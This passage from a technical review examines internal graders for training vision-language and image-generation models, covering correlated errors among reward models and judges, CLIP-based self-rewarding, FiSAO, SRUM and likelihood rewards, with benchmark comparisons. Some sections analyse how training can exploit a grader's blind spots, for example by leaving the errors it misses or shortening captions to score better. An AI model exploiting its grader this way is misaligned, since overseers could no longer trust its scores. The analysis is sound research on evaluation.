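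For language, the clearest evidence comes from reward models that share a pretraining run. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. For a given task and size, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them chose the best of N outputs, reward models from the same pretraining run scored its choice higher than those from other runs did, at all three sizes. Two reward models from different runs picked a different best of 16 outputs more than half the time, in both summarisation and dialogue.

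The experiment compares graders with one another, not a grader with the policy it grades, but it shows that shared weights can produce shared errors that ordinary tests don't reveal. Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run, and both worked better than one reward model. Yet even the more diverse ensembles rewarded summaries that were too short when the goal was factual accuracy and too wordy when the goal was overall quality, because every member made the same mistake. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that averaging reward models removes their independent errors, and that the policy converges to the one that is best under the average reward, including any bias the members share. Several probes on one frozen model should likewise reduce random errors without removing the errors they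 share.

An older example comes from the board game Go, where the program AlphaGo lost one game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol after Lee's 78th move. AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves, had given that move a probability of about one in 10,000. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind reported after the game that the value network, which estimates the chance of winning, still gave AlphaGo about 70% at move 79, and that its estimate dropped only around move 87. The two networks were separate, but the value network had learned from games that a version of the policy network played against itself, so positions that the policy rarely reached would have been rare in the value network's training data.

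### Outside models share errors too

Defenders of internal graders can reply that a grader from another developer may miss the same errors, because most large models learn from similar data by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) supports this reply. It compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using one model's answers to grade the others overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever the grader had made the same mistake.

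Much newer models also have this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an error rate of about 8%, when one judge was wrong, another was wrong roughly 60% of the time. Adjusting for question difficulty, as measured by how weaker open models did, hardly changed the correlations between frontier models, which suggests that hard questions don't explain the pattern.

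Using a different type of grader doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are a cheaper and faster way to score text against written criteria, and found that their errors were correlated. Some of this correlation may come from the reference labels, because when human raters disagree, two judges that both depart from the recorded label are counted as sharing an error. The paper could not separate this effect from other causes, such as similar training or a shared tendency to apply criteria too literally.

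Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows what such correlations cost. If one grader misses a share p₁ of errors and another misses a share p₂, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. In the example of 100 errors, the internal grader misses 44% and the outside grader 40%. With ρ at zero, both miss 17.6 errors, which gives the total of about 82 caught. With ρ at 0.26, the total is about 76, and with ρ at 0.56 it is about 69. The reply therefore succeeds against the figure of 82 but doesn't make the outside grader useless. Even with the high correlation that Hossain and colleagues found among frontier judges, it would add 13 errors to the internal grader's 56.

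Some evidence also suggests that more closely related models share more errors. In Kim and colleagues' data, a vision-language model from Meta and a related language-only model chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with one another.

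A useful grader needs accuracy as well as low error correlation, and accuracy often matters more. Gorbett and colleagues gave 15 open models the same true and false claims, and compared their written verdicts with linear probes on their hidden states. Two models both accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time in their written verdicts, and 9.1% of the time according to the probes. The improvement came entirely from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts (0.28 against 0.25). Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation for one type of probe from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced joint acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, joint acceptance rose slightly. These models judged fixed claims, and correlations may be higher when one model grades text that another has written.

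Probes can also make shared errors harder to notice. A simple way to check for errors without labels is to present a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and see whether the grader accepts both. Gorbett and colleagues found that probes trained on both versions often accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. The check misses this error because the two verdicts are consistent with each other. A classifier trained to find errors that two models shared did fairly well on familiar datasets, with an AUROC of 0.82, but scored only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

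Hossain and colleagues' results show the same tension between independence and accuracy. The errors of frontier judges and small open judges had a correlation of only 0.07, so adding five open judges to six frontier ones increased the independent evidence, by their measure, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six frontier judges. The three highly correlated judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did better than either group, at 93.3%.

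## Vision encoders that score their own model's text

The evidence for internal graders is strongest for object recognition, and the first vision-encoder graders mostly score object names. Two 2024 methods, Calibrated Self-Rewarding and FiSAO, use CLIP to grade the text of models that use the same kind of vision encoder.

### How a picture and a phrase get a match score

CLIP learns from photographs with captions. Each training step encodes a batch of images I₁ … Iₙ and their captions T₁ … Tₙ, then adjusts both encoders so that each image is easier to match with its own caption. For image i, the loss is

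−log( exp[cos(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)/τ] / Σⱼ exp[cos(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)/τ] ).

The sum runs over every caption in the batch, and τ is a learned constant that sets how much a small difference in cosine affects the loss. A second term does the same with images and captions swapped. The loss falls when an image moves closer to its own caption relative to the others, which is why the training is called contrastive.

Because the loss only compares captions with one another, no particular cosine similarity between image and text indicates that an object is present. In the kitchen photograph, the kettle might score 0.27 and the spoon beside it only 0.21, though both are there. The encoders also need only enough detail to distinguish the correct caption from the others in the batch. If the others describe beaches and dogs, the word "kettle" is enough to identify the kitchen, and training does little to make the encoders represent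 whether the kettle is on the table or under it. This helps explain why CLIP gives some visibly different pictures almost the same vector.

A single error also changes the score of a long text very little. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) scored 22,000 captions and an altered version of each against the same image, and the median cosine fell only from 0.303 to 0.294. CLIP processes at most 77 tokens, and these captions averaged 150 words, so in 43% of the pairs the alteration came after the cutoff and did not change the score.

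LLaVA-1.5's language model takes as input patch vectors from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder, so computing the score requires the original CLIP's last image layer and its projection into the space shared with text, as well as its text encoder. But nearly all of the image processing is the same, and the borrowed parts cannot restore visual detail that the image encoder has lost. For visual errors, the grader therefore shares the model's blind spots.

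This arrangement works because LLaVA's developers left CLIP's weights unchanged. If a developer keeps training the vision encoder together with the language model, the encoder's vectors gradually stop matching those of the original text encoder. The developer can still compute a score with the original CLIP, but its vision encoder is no longer the one the model uses.

### Calibrated Self-Rewarding

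To combine the CLIP match of a sentence s with the language model's own probabilities, Zhou and colleagues use the score

R(s) = λ · max(100 · cos(image, s), 0) + (1 − λ) · P(s),

where P(s) is the product of the probabilities that the language model gave to the tokens of s, and λ is 0.9. On its own, P(s) favours whatever the language model finds likely, which could include a cat on a kitchen table. The CLIP term is there to counteract this.

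The two terms are on very different scales. A sentence of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a P(s) of about 0.01, while a cosine of 0.27 gives a CLIP term of 27. Taken literally, the formula would give the language model almost no influence on the reward. Zhou and colleagues report average rewards of around 0.5, so their code presumably rescales at least one term.

The method builds responses one sentence at a time, continuing from the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates until the responses are complete. Zhou and colleagues cap new text at 74 tokens to stay within CLIP's limit. Each round of DPO uses the same roughly 13,000 images and prompts, with the previous round's model as the reference model.

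The method chooses preference pairs by total sentence score, so the false sentence about the cat raises a description's total even though its cosine is only 0.16. A description with that sentence therefore beats the same description without it. The method can penalise the sentence only by comparison with a description that has a better-matching sentence in its place. Even so, responses did not consistently get longer. After three rounds, the average length had fallen from 89 to 83 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and risen from 90 to 108 for the 13-billion-parameter version.

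Zhou and colleagues measured invented objects with CHAIR, which automatically compares the objects mentioned in a description with the photograph's labels. CHAIR-S is the share of descriptions with at least one invented object, and CHAIR-I is the share of mentioned objects that are invented. On 500 photographs from COCO, a large collection with labelled objects, CHAIR-S for the smaller model fell from 48.8% to 26.6% after one round and 21.0% after three. For the larger model, it fell from 48.3% to 28.0%.

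Much of this improvement did not require scores from the vision encoder. As a control, Zhou and colleagues trained each model on its own choices between pairs of responses it had sampled. CHAIR-S fell to 24.0% for the smaller model and 37.0% for the larger one. With the full method, it was 3 and 9 points lower, respectively.

The CLIP term clearly matters. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the final CHAIR-S from 40.8% to 28.2%. But the CLIP term did little alone. Averaged over all benchmarks, the smaller model scored 66.6 before training, 67.5 with only the CLIP term, 68.5 with only the language model's probabilities and 72.4 with both. The combination plausibly works better because the CLIP term measures how well the text fits the picture, while the probabilities keep it fluent and relevant to the prompt. The method had less effect on VILA, another vision-language model, whose CHAIR-S fell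 only from 31.0% to 28.0%.

### FiSAO, which scores one object at a time

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Verifiers*, argue that a sentence is too large a unit to score. They had LLaVA-1.5 caption 5,000 COCO photographs and used CHAIR to sort the objects in the captions into real and invented. The vision encoder's scores for whole sentences largely overlapped between the two groups, but when it scored each object word alone, invented objects generally scored lower.

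The overlap makes sense for a sentence such as "A kettle stands on a wooden table beside a sleeping cat", since most of it is true and CLIP compresses it into one vector. Cui and colleagues also report that sentence scores had a correlation of −0.01 with both BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words a caption shares with human-written captions. This is weaker evidence, because an accurate caption can use different words.

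Their method, FiSAO (Fine-Grained Self-Alignment Optimization), therefore rewards individual tokens. It begins with a list of object names from two image datasets, which Cui and colleagues expanded from 1,204 words to 5,678 with plurals and synonyms. The expansion is crude, with "purge" listed as a synonym for "cat", and "lead" and "moderate" as synonyms for "chair". Tokens outside the list get zero reward, so the method mostly ignores colours, counts and positions.

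Since a cosine has no fixed meaning, the method needs reference points. Cui and colleagues compute the average score μ_real of the real objects that the model mentions and the average score μ_inv of the invented ones, then add a margin δ to form two thresholds:

a = μ_real + δ and b = μ_inv − δ.

In slightly simplified form, an object word with score S earns

- (S − a) / (S_max − a) if S is above a,
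- (S − b) / (b − S_min) if S is below b,
- 0 in between.

S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest possible scores, so the reward lies between −1 and 1. Suppose real objects average 70, invented ones average 55, the margin is 10, and scores run from 5 to 100. The thresholds are then 80 and 45. A kettle that scores 85 gets a reward of 0.25, and a cat that scores 25 gets −0.5. A cat that scores 50 gets 0, even though its score is below the average for invented objects. Because the rule applies only to extreme scores, it reduces wrong rewards but leaves many errors without a penalty. This caution seems sensible because the encoder in Ren and colleagues' test marked few of the absent objects as absent.

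Cui and colleagues present FiSAO as needing no additional data or human annotation, but the two averages depend on ground-truth labels of which objects are in the photographs. The labels enter training only through these two numbers, so the amount of external feedback is small. However, it's hard to see how a developer would place the thresholds without it.

PPO then trains LoRA adapters on 8,000 image-and-prompt examples from the model's earlier training data. As Cui and colleagues write the rule, only scored tokens carry a KL penalty, so the penalty does not directly restrain most of the words in a description. For LLaVA-1.5, training took about six hours on four A100 processors.

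### FiSAO compared with outside feedback

Cui and colleagues compared FiSAO with three methods that get their preferences from outside the model. VLFeedback uses GPT-4V's ratings of responses from 12 models, LLaVA-RLHF uses human preferences, and POVID uses worse responses made partly by GPT-4V and partly by giving the model noisy images. The table also includes POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Lower CHAIR-S scores and higher POPE scores are better.

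| Feedback | LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S | LLaVA-1.5, POPE | InstructBLIP, CHAIR-S | InstructBLIP, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 85.9 | 60.3 | 84.8 |
| VLFeedback | 40.3 | 83.7 | 56.5 | 78.5 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 38.7 | 81.5 | 51.2 | 79.0 |
| POVID | 35.2 | 86.9 | 51.5 | 84.6 |
| FiSAO | 39.9 | 85.7 | 42.2 | 84.7 |

On LLaVA-1.5, FiSAO roughly matched the outside methods. With 500 photographs, sampling error alone is about 2 points, so only POVID's lead is large enough to be worth noting.

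Even this comparison is uncertain, because the two papers report different baselines. Zhou and colleagues give the same CHAIR figures as Cui and colleagues for the three outside methods on LLaVA-1.5, but they report a CHAIR-S of 48.8 for the untrained model rather than 54.3. Zhou and colleagues took most of these figures from an earlier paper. If Cui and colleagues did too, they measured FiSAO and its baseline under different conditions from the outside methods. Measured against a baseline of 54.3 for FiSAO and 48.8 for the others, POVID cut CHAIR-S by 28%, FiSAO by 27%, LLaVA-RLHF by 21% and VLFeedback by 17%.

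FiSAO's advantage is much larger on InstructBLIP, where it cut CHAIR-S by 18 points, compared with 9 for the best outside method. But Cui and colleagues list the grader there as a CLIP ViT-L model, whereas the released InstructBLIP uses a larger encoder, ViT-g/14 from the EVA-CLIP family. Unless they replaced InstructBLIP's encoder, the grader came from another model, so FiSAO's clearest win over outside feedback may itself have relied on a different kind of outside feedback.

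The result on LLaVA-1.5 also depends heavily on the margin. CHAIR-S was 39.9 with a margin of 10, but 53.3 with a margin of 5 and 56.5 with a margin of 20. Only the margin of 10 clearly beat the untrained model. A wide margin leaves few tokens with any reward, which would explain the failure at 20. The failure at 5 is more worrying because it suggests that the encoder's less extreme scores were too unreliable to help. A developer would need labelled photographs to find the right margin, and those labels are another form of external feedback.

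POPE barely changed on either model, so FiSAO seems to have changed which objects the model mentions unprompted without making it better at recognising objects when asked. The fall in CHAIR-S could also partly reflect shorter captions, since naming fewer objects leaves fewer chances to be wrong. On LLaVA-1.5, BLEU rose while METEOR, a caption score that gives more weight to completeness, fell from 0.293 to 0.281. This is consistent with shorter captions but doesn't confirm them. Two of the outside methods lowered POPE by 2 to 6 points, a drop that FiSAO avoided.

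Cui and colleagues also plotted the encoder's scores for invented objects before and after training. The scores rose, which they interpret as better agreement between the language model and the vision encoder. But the invented objects are still not in the pictures, so higher scores mean that the remaining errors are harder for the encoder to detect. One would expect this when training removes the errors that a grader detects and leaves the ones it misses.

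Zhou et al. and Cui et al. each prove, for a simplified linear model, that adding the encoder's score improves the output. Both proofs assume that CLIP was trained on enough data to recover the signal that images and text share. The proofs therefore don't cover errors in the encoder itself, which are the main reason to doubt such a grader.

### Tests on newer models and different designs

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP date from 2023. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) shuffled the patches of document images and measured how much worse models predicted text about the documents. The loss rose by 0.19 nats (a unit of prediction error) for LLaVA-1.5 and by 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with vision encoders. LLaVA-1.5 therefore got much less from the arrangement of the image, partly because its encoder works at a low resolution. A stronger encoder might be a better grader,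 but a stronger policy might also leave fewer errors that the encoder can catch.

It is hard to find tests that use a vision encoder's match score as a reward for a current model. *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (2026) lists CLIP similarity as one of several captioning rewards, alongside others that favour captions from which a model can reconstruct or retrieve the original image. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) keeps the idea of penalising individual hallucinated tokens, but trains a separate reward model to find them. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) still uses one of the older models, InstructBLIP, as its baseline.

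Vision-SR1 is the best-tested alternative on newer models. It rewards a description if the model can answer the question correctly from that description alone, and it doesn't use the vision encoder as a grader. If the question is what colour the kettle is, a description that leaves out the colour should fail.

Li and colleagues trained on about 47,000 questions and included a control that rewarded only the final answer on the same data. The average score over seven benchmarks was:

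| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | With description reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

Most of the improvement in the two Qwen models came from the answer key. The description reward added less than 2 points to their scores, but it accounted for most of MiMo's gain.

It's less clear that the descriptions became more faithful. Li and colleagues counted how often a model answered correctly even though Gemini 2.5 Flash could not reach the answer from the model's description. They report that the description reward lowered this rate from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but a simple average of their seven benchmark results is 8.7% with or without the reward. For the smaller Qwen model, the simple average fell from 9.1% to 8.4%.

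The reward also has gaps. It does not penalize a description for inventing a cat if the question is about the kettle, and a description can pass by stating the answer outright. *SafeCap* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its method, in which a frozen text-only model reads the policy's captions. Because that model never receives the image, the reward cannot by itself identify factual errors in a caption.

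Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) use CLIP differently in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*. They found that LLaVA-1.5 invents objects most often at the start of a new phrase, so they use a CLIP model to check each phrase as LLaVA writes it. To get training data, they first provoke errors with noisy images and prompts that invite speculation. They then show LLaVA the clean image, ask whether each phrase is true, and train the CLIP model on its answers, giving more weight to confident ones.

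As the language model writes, this CLIP model scores each phrase. If the score is too low, the system tries other likely first words for the phrase and keeps the best result. If the score is still too low, the system adjusts the strength of a correction to the language model's token probabilities. The language model's weights never change, so training cannot teach it to exploit the grader, but every response takes extra computation.

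This relies on models being better at checking claims than at writing descriptions, a gap that *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* also reports and uses to build preference pairs. The models that Wang and Lai tested confirmed roughly half of the objects they had invented, so the labels probably contain many errors. Even so, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S improved from 46.3 to 10.1 on one benchmark, about the same as the 10.5 that RLAIF-V reached by training on preferences from outside the model.

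Methods that used outside supervision did better than phase-wise self-reward on AMBER, another benchmark. Phase-wise self-reward cut CHAIR from 7.8 to 3.9, while RLAIF-V reached 2.9 and another method trained on outside data reached 2.1. The share of real objects that the descriptions covered also fell, from 51.0% to 48.2% with phase-wise self-reward and to 50.2% with RLAIF-V, so some of the improvement came from leaving objects out.

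This grader isn't strictly internal, because training has turned the CLIP model into a separate network and its labels come from the whole vision-language model. It is closer to an imitation of the model's own judgement that takes less compute, and it will tend to repeat the errors that the model confirms when prompted. *IRIS* drops the separate grader and takes its preferences from the model's own log-probabilities.

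### Models without a vision encoder

Some recent models, such as Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL, have no vision encoder to use as a grader. They cut the image into patches and pass the pixels almost directly to the language model, which learns to process them. Without a separately trained image encoder and a matching text encoder, these models lack the parts needed for Calibrated Self-Rewarding or FiSAO.

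Encoder-free models lack this grader but can still read images almost as well. In the shuffled-document test, Ge and colleagues measured 0.53 to 0.76 nats for these models, which overlaps with the range for recent models with encoders and is well above LLaVA-1.5's score. A pretrained encoder still seems to help somewhat. With similar numbers of image tokens, a larger Gemma 4 model with an encoder scored 0.20 nats higher than the 12-billion-parameter model without one.

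A developer can still score an encoder-free model's text with CLIP, but CLIP then shares no weights with the policy, so its score is external feedback. This may reduce shared blind spots, because the two networks learned separately to process images. To keep the grader internal, the developer would have to attach a probe to the language model's hidden states. The probe would need labels that mark objects as real or invented, whereas CLIP learns to score matches from ordinary captions.

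## Image understanding that scores image generation in the same model

The CLIP-based methods grade text about an existing image. If a model can also generate images, a developer can use its image-understanding component to grade the images the model generates.

### Models that read and draw

Unified multimodal models, which both interpret and generate images, differ mainly in how much of the model the two abilities share. Janus-Pro uses one language-model backbone for both and generates images by predicting image tokens one after another, the way it predicts text. X-Omni also predicts image tokens, but then converts them into pixels with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. Bagel uses separate but connected sub-networks for the two abilities.

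*Learning to Generate via Understanding* notes that models can be better at recognising a mismatched picture than at generating a matching one, and attributes this gap partly to training that supervises understanding more than generation. The paper tested whether a wider gap leaves more room for improvement, using two versions of X-Omni. The weaker version understood images slightly better than the regular one but scored only 0.21, compared with 0.68, on GenEval, a benchmark that uses object detectors to check the objects, counts, colours and positions in generated pictures. Training on the model's own scores added about 0.29 to the weaker version's GenEval score and 0.13 to the regular version's. This is consistent with a wider gap leaving more room for improvement, but a model that starts at 0.21 can also gain more from almost any useful reward.

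The model doesn't always recognise its own mistakes, however. In *AlphaGRPO*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Bagel check a picture it had drawn of a hand holding scissors, both casting a shadow on a wall. Bagel answered that the picture fulfilled the prompt, although the shadow was wrong. When told that the picture contained mistakes, it identified the shadow as wrong. A model told to find mistakes may also report them in a correct picture, so the second prompt wouldn't necessarily make a better grader. But the example suggests that how a developer obtains the score could matter as much as what the model can perceive.

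### Ratings for the whole picture and its regions

In SRUM, Jin and colleagues have Bagel rate its own pictures. A separate segmentation model outlines regions, and Bagel's understanding branch names the object in each region and rates it from −1 to 1 for relevance and quality. The branch also rates the layout of the whole picture, and the method rescales this global score to run from 0 to 1 before multiplying it by each region's score. Without the rescaling, a bad region in a bad picture would earn a positive reward, because both scores would be negative.

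The drawing part learns to predict a velocity, the direction between a picture and random noise, at each point in the image. Jin and colleagues write the loss as two terms with the same target, which combine into

(αR + λ)(v_θ − v)².

Here α is the global score, R is the region's score, v is the velocity computed from the generated picture, v_θ is the model's prediction and λ is 0.5. For the prompt "a microwave hidden by a horse", Bagel gave one picture a global score of 1, the horse 0.95 and the floor 0. Training imitates the horse with a weight of 1.45 and the floor with a weight of 0.5. Training moves away from what the model drew only if αR is below −0.5, which makes the weight negative. A region rated −0.3 in a picture with a perfect layout still gets a weight of 0.2.

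SRUM raised Bagel's score on T2I-CompBench, a test of prompts that combine several objects and attributes, from 82.18 to 86.55. On T2I-ReasonBench, whose prompts require more reasoning, the score rose from 43.82 to 46.75. Training on the same pictures without the ratings raised it only to 45.37, so the ratings account for slightly less than half of that gain. On GenEval, the average over the six categories rose by less than one point.

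### Recovering the prompt from the picture

A developer can compute a likelihood score instead of prompting the understanding branch for a rating. The branch receives the picture followed by the original prompt, and the developer records the probability it assigns to each prompt token. In GvU, the method of *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, the score is the geometric mean of these probabilities. The paper calls this a token-level reward, although each picture receives a single number.

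Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, use the mean log-likelihood:

R(x, y) = (1 / (T − 1)) Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, y).

Here x is the prompt, T is its number of tokens, y is the generated picture, and the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. One pass over the picture and prompt gives every probability, because the model doesn't write a description. Huang, Zhang and colleagues call the method SpectraReward when the grader is another model, and Self-SpectraReward when it is the policy's own understanding branch. If R and GvU's score count the same tokens, R is the logarithm of GvU's score, so the two rank pictures in the same order.

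Suppose the prompt is "a photo of two cats", and the model draws one picture with two cats and another with five. With invented log-probabilities, the scores might be:

| Prompt token | Picture with two cats | Picture with five cats |
|---|---|---|
| photo | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| of | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| two | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| cats | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean | −0.9 | −1.4 |

The whole difference comes from the word "two". Huang, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with real pictures. When the prompt asked for two cats and the picture showed five, most of the drop in likelihood came from the word "two". When a chair replaced a guitar, the likelihood of "guitar" dropped sharply.

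Some of each score has nothing to do with the picture. The word "of" is easy to predict after "photo", whatever the model has drawn. To correct for this language prior, a developer could subtract c, the average log-likelihood of the prompt without any picture. But the training algorithm draws a group of pictures for each prompt and compares each score with the group's average, R̄. Because c is the same for every picture in the group, it cancels:

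(Rᵢ − c) − (R̄ − c) = Rᵢ − R̄.

In the example, the average is −1.15, so the correct picture scores 0.25 above it and the wrong one 0.25 below, for any value of c. In GvU, the prior multiplies every score in the group by the same factor, which cancels when the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation.

The cancellation removes the constant, but the prior can still make the score less sensitive to some errors. In "a horse with four legs", the word "four" is easy to guess from the text, so a picture of a five-legged horse might score only slightly lower than a correct one. The score also depends only on words in the prompt. Huang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of "hot coffee", which implies steam without mentioning it. They also note that the reward doesn't directly target beauty or safety.

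The choice of score made a large difference with the same grader. Bagel started at 84.0 on GenEval. Training on its own ratings from 1 to 5 lowered this to 77.7, and training on its probability of answering "yes" to whether the picture showed the prompt lowered it to 83.1. Training on the likelihood score raised it to 89.5. SRUM's ratings helped Bagel, but they cover separate regions, and SRUM's loss also keeps the model close to the pictures it already draws.

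### Bagel's own branch against eight external graders

A July 2026 study by Huang, Zhang and colleagues compares an internal grader with external ones. They trained Bagel with the likelihood score from nine graders: Bagel's own understanding branch and eight versions of other vision-language models. Each run had 380 training steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 pictures per prompt. TIIF-Bench tests how well pictures follow short and long instructions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

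| Grader | GenEval | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | 83.6 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Gemma3-12B, pretrained only | 88.7 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| Gemma3-12B | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 84.5 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 84.9 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
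| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Bagel's own branch | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

Larger graders were not always better. Qwen3-VL-235B did worse than both smaller Qwen models on all three measures. Parameter counts also overstate some size differences, because the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues report that Bagel's own branch beat the best external grader by 1.2 points on GenEval. That is its lead over Qwen3-VL-30B, but the pretrained Gemma model scored 88.7, so the lead over the best external result is 0.8. On the other three benchmarks, they compared Bagel's branch only with Qwen3-VL-30B:

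| Benchmark | Before training | Qwen3-VL-30B as grader | Own branch as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval2 (a newer version of GenEval) | 23.6 | 31.8 | 33.9 |
| DPG-Bench (long, detailed prompts) | 85.0 | 88.1 | 87.7 |
| WISE (prompts that need world knowledge) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| WISE, with written reasoning before drawing | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The WISE results are for images at a resolution of 1,024 pixels instead of 512. The reported 2-point lead on WISE appears only when Bagel writes out its reasoning first. Without that step, neither grader improved the score. At the higher resolution, Bagel's own understanding branch also led as a grader on DPG-Bench, by 87.0 to 86.5, and each grader led on some of the TIIF results.

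The internal grader's advantage is therefore clearest on GenEval and GenEval2. Training with it produced the largest gains over the untrained model in counting (74.1 to 84.4) and position (71.0 to 81.5). The gain in position contrasts with the poor performance of vision encoder readouts on spatial relations, but an understanding branch also includes a language model.

A lead of 0.8 points is small for a comparison that gives one result per grader. In another test with Bagel's own branch, Huang, Zhang and colleagues changed only how strongly the algorithm scaled each prompt's differences from the average. This kept the ranking of pictures within each group the same, but the GenEval score fell by 1.1 points, more than that lead. The comparison of graders supports using Bagel's branch in place of a much larger grader, but doesn't establish that it is better than all the other graders.

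### Does a grader work better when it matches the policy?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that Bagel's understanding branch does well because it shares a tokenizer, a vision encoder and pretraining data with the part that generates images. This would make it especially good at interpreting the kind of images Bagel generates, even if other models understand images better in general.

OmniGen2, whose understanding branch is the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, showed a similar pattern. Its average over GenEval, DPG-Bench and the two TIIF scores rose from 79.70 to 83.72 with Qwen3-VL-30B as the grader, and to 84.85 with its own branch as the grader. Compared with Qwen3-VL-30B, grading with its own branch gave scores 1.4 points higher on GenEval and 3.4 points higher on long TIIF prompts, but slightly lower on the other two. This makes it less likely that the result for Bagel was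 a fluke.

However, Bagel's branch also received information that the external graders did not. Bagel has one encoder for understanding images and another, a variational autoencoder (VAE), that compresses them into the format it uses to generate images. By default, the grader received features from both. Without the VAE features, training reached 87.8 on GenEval, 83.6 on short TIIF prompts and 84.7 on long ones, below Qwen3-VL-30B on all three. Sharing a tokenizer, an understanding encoder and pretraining data was therefore not enough to produce the lead. Access to the generator's image format could still count as a match between grader and policy, but it is a narrower explanation. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also chose to include the VAE features because doing so gave better average results on these same benchmarks.

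Differences in how models assign probabilities are a plausible rival explanation. The likelihood score depends on how well a model predicts captions, and instruction tuning may weaken that ability. The pretrained Gemma model beat its instruction-tuned version by 1.2 points on GenEval and 2.3 on short TIIF prompts, and tied it on long ones. The pretrained model also came within 0.8 points of Bagel's branch on GenEval without any special match to Bagel. The InternVL models needed the extra instruction "Describe the image" to give stable scores, so some external graders may have done worse because the input format suited them less.

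Jin and colleagues' results raise the same question. With SRUM, Bagel scored 88.37 on T2I-CompBench when its own branch supplied the ratings, 88.01 when Qwen2.5-VL-32B did and 87.52 when Qwen2.5-VL-7B did. On saved pictures, the internal ratings correlated at 0.58 with the scores of the model that judged the benchmark, compared with 0.43 for external ratings. The judge was a Qwen2.5-VL model, so any bias would be expected to favour the external graders. The internal ratings were evidently better calibrated for these pictures, but this could be because Bagel's branch was well matched to Bagel's pictures or because it responded better to the rating prompts.

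Shared biases are a less likely explanation for the benchmark gains. If the grader scored Bagel's typical mistakes highly, those scores could rise during training, but GenEval's object detectors would not count those mistakes as correct. Shared biases could still affect qualities that the benchmarks don't measure.

Having each model's understanding branch grade the other model's pictures would test the matching hypothesis more directly. If Bagel's branch were the best grader for Bagel's pictures but not for OmniGen2's, and the reverse were true for OmniGen2's branch, the match would be the likely cause. If one branch were better for both generators, it would just be the better grader. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested each internal grader only on its own model, so their results cannot distinguish these possibilities.

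### What training does to the understanding branch

SRUM separates the grader from the model being trained most clearly, because its stored scores come entirely from the starting weights. After training, six of seven measures of image understanding were slightly lower. For example, MMBench fell from 85.0 to 84.8, and the MME cognition score fell from 701 to 677. The seventh, MMVP, which tests fine visual differences, rose from 69.3 to 70.0. Training on the same pictures without ratings lowered all seven, so the ratings probably did not cause the declines.

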